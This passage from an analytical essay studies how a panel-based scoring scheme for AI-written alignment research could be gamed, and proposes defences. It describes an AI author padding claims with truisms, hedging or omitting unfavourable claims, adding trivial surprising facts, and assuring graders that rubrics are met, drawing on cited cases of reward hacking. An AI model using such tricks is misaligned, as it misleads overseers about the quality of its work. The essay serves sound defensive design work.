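The seven truisms now add about 0.01 instead of 0.245. The author would need roughly 480 of them to get back to 0.845. But the defence works only when the padding is very obvious. Seven agreed claims with a prior of 90% would still raise the score to 0.69.

The same idea can handle repetition and splitting if each claim's prior takes account of the claims before it. A paraphrase of C1 is certain once C1 is on the list, so it weighs nothing. Splitting makes no difference to the total weight, because

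> −log P(a and b) = −log P(a) − log P(b, given a)

However finely an author divides C1, the pieces together weigh what C1 did. Combining C2 and 3a produces a claim with the weight of both, if the two are independent. Here are all the tricks under both rules, with a prior of 95% for the hedged version of C2:

| Change to the text | Plain average | Weighted by surprise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
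| Seven truisms added | 0.845 | 0.61 |
| C1 restated four times | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| C1 split into four, C2 and 3a combined | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| C2 hedged | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| C2 omitted | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Surprise weights work well against claims an author adds to raise its score, but they do almost nothing to stop it from removing claims. Hedging C2 still raises the score because it removes the claim that lowered the average, and the average leaves out claims the author chose not to make.

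The priors are also hard to estimate accurately. Jiang and colleagues warn that CORE is limited by the quality of the models used to assess entailment and probability. The choice of extractor also affects it. With the finer splitter by Wanner and colleagues, uninformative biographies scored 43.6% after correction, not far below the 48.3% for normal ones. If a language model estimates the priors for research claims, the AI author could learn to phrase truisms so that this model assigns them a low probability.

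### Does this reward mere novelty?

Under surprise weights, adding wild claims that raters reject would lower the score. Suppose the author adds a claim with a prior of 1% and raters reject it, so that it scores 0.05. Because the claim has a large weight, the document score falls from 0.60 to 0.22. To gain from a surprising claim, the author has to persuade the raters, which is roughly what research should do.

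Claims that are surprising but trivial are a bigger problem. "The final training run used random seed 4,817" has a prior of about one in 10,000, and anyone with the logs can confirm it. The claim's weight is 9.2, more than 13 times that of C2. If it scores 0.95, this one sentence raises the document score to 0.89, more than the seven truisms achieved under the plain average. Extra decimal places work the same way, because each digit makes a number about ten times less predictable and adds 2.3 to the claim's weight.

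Capping each claim's weight at that of a claim with a 50% prior would limit this, but reporting the random seed would still raise the score to 0.69. That is too much for an irrelevant number, and an author can report many of them.

Surprise weights also undervalue confirmation. Take an established result that informed readers think has a 90% chance of holding up in a new model. A paper that confirms it gets a weight of 0.11, while a paper that reports a failure gets 2.30, about 22 times as much. Some of those failures will be flukes, and the reward would make authors keen to find them. A fairer weight would depend on how uncertain the answer was before the experiment:

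> −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Here p is the prior probability that the result holds up. With p = 0.9, both outcomes have a weight of 0.33, so the author has no reason to prefer either. This weighting doesn't help with the random seed, whose value was also very uncertain beforehand.

Rival schools may disagree about the prior as well. Theorists might find it obvious that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, while empirical researchers might be surprised. If the designer uses the highest prior in any school, a paper gets little credit for convincing one school of what another already believed, though that seems worth rewarding. Using the lowest prior would preserve that credit, but one unusually sceptical school could then give a commonplace claim a large weight.

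It therefore seems safer to use surprise mainly as a filter, as CORE does. The panel could drop claims that every school considered nearly certain beforehand and count the rest equally within each sentence.

### Other defences and how to get round them

A *claim budget* limits how many claims count. If only three count and the author picks them, it can submit C1 and two truisms and score 0.93. If the raters choose, they should leave out the truisms, but claims beyond the budget then can't lower the score. *CoRe* (2026), a paper about video search, reports a similar failure. A model that rewrote search queries learned to append clauses covering several things the user might have meant. The scorer cut off each query at a length limit, so text past the limit couldn't reduce the reward. The equivalent in a research paper would be careful central claims and an extravagant discussion section. Rating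 a random sample of the remaining claims, as proposed earlier, would give the author some reason to be careful everywhere.

Raters could apply a *relevance test*, dropping any claim that could be false without weakening the main conclusion. This would remove claims about the random seed. An author could respond by choosing a very broad thesis, or by adding "this matters because" to every truism.

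Relevance filters also make mistakes. Amatya and colleagues had two people label a sample of claims that a language model had already sorted by relevance. Where the two people agreed with each other, they also agreed with the model on 99% of the claims it had kept, but on only 55% of those it had removed. On a panel, such a filter could drop the limitations that theorists most want to see, because limitations don't support the conclusion. The filter should therefore keep claims that bear on the conclusion in either direction, and one school's vote should be enough to keep a claim.

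A penalty for hedging is easy to automate. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to caption images with a claim-level reward, counts hedges by matching the caption against a fixed list of patterns. The model can hedge once per 90 words without penalty, and each further hedge multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it to 61%. That might suit image captions, but in research it would penalize a careful author for writing "may" where the evidence calls for it. A less careful author could avoid the listed phrases and write "There are respects in which honesty improved." It would be better to ask raters whether the evidence supports a stronger claim than the one the author made. If most raters in every school say yes, the claim goes back to the author.

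*Mandatory rating of the main claim* is the only one of these defences aimed directly at omission. The panel would have to vote on every paper's thesis, with the extra weight, veto or cap described earlier. To stop the author from naming a harmless thesis instead, a reader from each school could write one sentence stating what the author wants the audience to believe, and the panel would vote on those sentences. If the author only hinted at 3b, the panel would then still vote on it. The author could still write so vaguely that each reader describes a thesis their own school likes, but three different sentences would at least make the vagueness visible.

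For commissioned research, the designer could also fix the question in advance, such as "Does this method still work on a model that can recognise tests?" Every paper would have to answer it, and "We can't tell" would earn a modest fixed score. An author could no longer gain by dropping the question, though it might answer "We can't tell" too often if that score were generous. A fixed question wouldn't suit exploratory work, where the most useful result may answer a question nobody asked.

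### Fooling the panel's stand-in

These defences assume that people do the rating. But for most of the training, a cheaper grader would have to predict their votes, and the AI author could exploit the grader's weaknesses too.

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six automatic measures of whether a summary agrees with its source. The researchers added phrases with no factual content to the summaries, such as an assurance that the summary was faithful to the document. For most of the measures, this raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting real errors did. Even adding the fragment "The document discusses" raised scores. In an example they chose for its effect, the score of a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

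GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the summaries directly, was much harder to fool, but it sometimes used information from outside the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it ranked the unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate. A grader that is meant to predict theorists' votes might likewise judge their position instead of predicting how they would vote.

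Models can learn to assure the grader that their work meets its criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a model trained against a grading rubric increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation was missing, and that the judge could reward this. The remedy was to regrade suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion. An answer lost credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. The cheaper grader on a panel could follow the same rule, so that a sentence like "We rigorously rule out alternative explanations" would earn no credit unless the grader could quote the experiment that ruled them out.

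Before any training, the designer could test the whole scheme the way Jiang and colleagues tested FActScore. The designer would give a model a finished paper and ask it to raise the paper's score without changing the results. Some gains would be legitimate, because rewording alone can make an overstated claim accurate. Researchers from each school could therefore read both versions, without knowing which was the original, and say which one told them more. If the rewrite scored higher but they preferred the original, the designer would know which trick to block first.

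## Does agreement between schools show that a claim is true?

Suppose the author has used no tricks, and 90% of the raters in every school endorse a claim. One reason to believe the claim is that the schools tend to make different mistakes. An empirical researcher may trust a test too much and an interpretability researcher may trust a probe too much, but for every school to endorse a false claim, both of them and the theorists would have to miss the error.

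If the schools' mistakes are independent, their agreement is strong evidence. Treat each school as a single voter that endorses 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and take a claim that is as likely to be true as false. One school's endorsement raises its probability to 70%. Endorsement by all three raises it to

> 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93

The best-known result of this kind is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, which applies to majority votes on yes-or-no questions that have a correct answer. If every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 15 is right about 79% of the time, and in a group of 61 about 94%.

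### Where the theorem's conditions fail

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that secret voting doesn't make votes independent in the sense the theorem requires. Voters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake if they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts and methods. Alignment researchers from different schools read much of the same literature and study many of the same models, so a flaw in a popular benchmark could mislead all of them.

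Even a modest amount of shared error makes agreement much less informative. Suppose that for one claim in five, something the schools have in common leads all three to endorse it whether or not it is true. On the other claims they err independently, as before. If all three endorse a claim, the probability that it is true is now

> (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7³) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7³ + 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³) ≈ 0.68

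One school's endorsement alone would give a 63% chance that the claim is true, so the other two add only five points. Unanimous endorsement by ten such schools would give just 53%, because ten fallible schools would rarely all agree unless something they shared caused them to.

Forecasters have made shared errors about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for domain experts and *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting events. The two groups disagreed widely about whether AI would cause human extinction, but often agreed about AI's near future. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds that both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters were further off, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and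 wrong*. The two groups' agreement about near-term AI was therefore poor evidence that they were right, even though they disagreed so much about the long term.

The theorem also requires voters to be right more often than not. That is plausible for C1, the measured fall in deceptive answers, but nobody has a track record on 3b, the claim about systems far beyond human ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this requirement is hard to combine with independence. To treat voters' errors as independent, we have to hold fixed everything the voters share, including their evidence. But when that evidence is misleading, most voters will be wrong.

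A revised theorem allows for such cases. Under it, larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy levels off at the share of cases in which the common evidence points the right way, plus half of those in which it points neither way. If the evidence about more capable systems pointed the wrong way 30% of the time and the right way otherwise, even an enormous panel would be wrong 30% of the time. A new kind of evidence might reduce that error rate, but adding more raters wouldn't.

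Agreement is therefore most trustworthy for claims like C1, which somebody could check anyway. Another problem with C2 is that the schools may be endorsing different claims about honesty.

### A true claim that refutes a school

The cross-school score can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving a low score to an important truth. Consider this claim:

- **D:** Honesty tests on today's models reliably predict how far more capable models will behave.

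If claim D is true, the theory school is wrong about something central. Suppose the evidence for D is good, and 95% of empirical researchers and 85% of interpretability researchers endorse it, but only 10% of theorists do. A claim's score is the lowest share of endorsement in any school, so D scores 0.10. A foolish claim that only 10% of each school endorses would get the same score.

The theorists' rejection decides D's score, but it is very weak evidence about whether D is true. Suppose theorists would endorse a claim like this 10% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Someone who initially gave D a 50% chance of being true would lower that only to 49% after a rejection, but would raise it to 67% after an endorsement. An endorsement is the strongest evidence when it comes from the school with the most to lose. Theorists may still have the best objection to D,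 so the designer should collect their reasons as well as their votes.

The example text scored 0.60 with C1, C2 and 3a. Adding D lowers the score to (0.90 + 0.20 + 0.70 + 0.10) / 4, or about 0.48. Under Halpern and colleagues' training formula, with β = 10, training multiplies the probability of the version with D, relative to that of the version without it, by about 0.29. An author trained this way would learn to avoid any result that decides between the schools, although a divided field may need those results most.

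### What eight weeks of argument changed

Disputed claims could be useful if they led rivals to work out what would settle the dispute. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to test or explain their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024), reports the results of one between 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an extremely long-lasting collapse.

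The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts. The project found them through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community. For eight weeks in spring 2023, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

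The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions may have contributed little to that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited as a reason the attention policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the forecasts moved so little.

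The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would usually be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two groups mostly favoured different questions. The concerned group wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

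Some of the apparent disagreement turned out to be about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Their median forecasts for a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years were also fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

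They also still disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would remain for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected more general habits of thought. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and had in mind the many species that died out after humans arrived. The empirical and theory schools are divided in a similar way.

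For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that trusted peers changing their minds would signal new information. Relying on peers in this way is sensible, but it means that 20 votes from one school may represent far fewer than 20 independent judgements.

This was a small group, and its forecasts predate the current generation of AI systems. Forecasts about 2100 are also unusually hard to test. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. About a third reported some change in their beliefs, about a quarter reported none, and most of the others gave complicated answers. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open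 them a little wider". Since everyone who replied came from a project that was published or nearly finished, the true rate of success is probably lower.

### A test that both sides accepted

Rivals who disagree about an answer can sometimes agree on how to test it. An ambitious recent example concerns two theories of consciousness. *Global neuronal workspace theory* holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. *Integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find that network mainly at the back of the cortex.

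*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan for the experiment and was published two years before the results. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory had agreed with neutral researchers on the experiment, the predictions, and what would count as passing or failing. Neutral teams then ran the experiment. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports that they used three techniques to record the brain activity of 256 people while images of faces, objects and letters appeared for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

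| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | What the teams found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | The prefrontal cortex has it. | The back of the cortex has the most, and the prefrontal cortex adds nothing. | Both areas distinguished faces from objects. The prefrontal cortex showed little or nothing about which way a face was turned. |
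| How long does it last? | There is a burst of activity when the image appears and another when it disappears. | Activity lasts as long as the image does. | The back of the cortex kept information about the type of image, but not about which way a face was turned. The prefrontal cortex showed no clear second burst. |
| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with areas that recognise faces or objects. | Areas at the back stay synchronised throughout. | The agreed measure supported neither theory. A later, exploratory one partly supported the workspace theory. |

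Ferrante and colleagues conclude that the results match some predictions of each theory and seriously challenge central parts of both. They declined to name a winner and published each side's interpretation alongside their own. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that workspace supporters have since published a separate reading of the same data. Either side can also revise its view of where in the brain consciousness arises and keep the mathematical or computational core of its theory, which the experiment didn't test directly. The dispute continues, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a new agreed experiment on monkeys and mice.

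A panel that rewarded only agreement would have discouraged both theories from the start. The experiment was worth rewarding even though neither side gave up its theory, because it produced findings both could accept, such as the missing second burst, and clarified what each theory still has to explain.

### Penalize, ignore or credit?

A designer could treat disputed claims in three ways. If a claim counts as disputed when at least 75% of one school endorses it and at most 25% of another does, then C2 and D are both disputed. The third row of the table assumes that D comes with a proposed test that at least 70% of each school accepts as fair. D then scores 0.70 instead of 0.10.

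| Treatment | Text without D | Text with D | What the author could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize: every claim gets its lowest share | 0.60 | 0.48 | Leave D out. |
| Ignore: disputed claims don't count | 0.80 | 0.80 | Make claims that please one school, since nobody else's objection costs anything. |
| Credit: a disputed claim can earn the score of its test | 0.60 | 0.63 | Include D and propose a test that its opponents will accept. |

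Penalizing disputed claims is safest if the main danger is an AI author that persuades one school of something false. But one bad claim shouldn't be enough to condemn a whole text. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a different kind of dispute, over whether research proposals are original. Its program, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into about two or three claims and rates how fully earlier papers cover each one. A language model then judges the proposal from all the ratings together.

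Liu and colleagues tested ClaimNov on 160 proposals based on conference papers, each with a contribution that a reviewer had called already established. ClaimNov treated the dispute as applying to one claim, and it rejected only 3% of the proposals whose papers the conference had accepted. On a separate set of 400 ideas that researchers later published in some form, it wrongly rejected 1.5%. When the team changed the rule so that a proposal failed if earlier work covered even one central claim, the wrongful rejection rate on that set rose to 56.8%. The stricter rule caught all 380 disguised copies of published papers, compared with 367 under the original rule.

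Liu and colleagues suggest that a check like this could serve as a reward for AI scientists, because it wouldn't penalize work that builds on earlier results. Their results support keeping a disputed claim visible without rejecting the whole text because of it. They don't show how to score disputes about truth, because a novelty checker can look for the earlier paper, while a panel has no such record for D. Even for novelty, ClaimNov's top-ranked paper matched the one the reviewer had named in only 21% of cases.

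Crediting disputed claims that come with an agreed test seems the best of the three treatments, provided that agreeing to a test commits people to something. For D, the author could propose to predict, from honesty tests on a small model, how often a much more capable one will deceive people when it has good reason to think nobody is checking. Before anyone runs the test, raters would state how confident they are in D now and how confident they would be after each result. Here are two invented answers:

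| Rater | Confidence in D now | Chance of an accurate prediction | Confidence if accurate | Confidence if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 90% | 85% | 95% | 62% |
| Theory | 10% | 20% | 30% | 5% |

Each rater's current confidence must equal the average of their confidence after each of the two results, weighted by how likely each result is. For the theorist, 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. A rater who would lower their confidence after one result must therefore raise it after the other. The gap between these two raters is 80 points now and would shrink to 65 or 57, depending on the result. If neither rater's confidence would change by more than a point or two, the test shouldn't earn any credit, even if everyone calls it fair.

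The designer shouldn't require too much movement, because the best shared crux on AI risk was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. But a low requirement would allow tests of side issues. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), from another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, warns that insisting on a prediction from every theory can push experiments towards peripheral points. An AI author would have an incentive to look for such points, since rivals accept a test more easily when little depends on it.

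Agreeing on tests also takes time. Most of the scholars Isch and colleagues questioned found these projects harder than their usual research, partly because of long discussions about methods. A panel could do this for a few central claims, but not for every disputed sentence. The panel should also withhold part of the credit until somebody has run the test, so that the author can't earn full credit just by proposing tests. It should then award the rest whatever the result, because otherwise the author would learn to propose only the tests it expected to pass.
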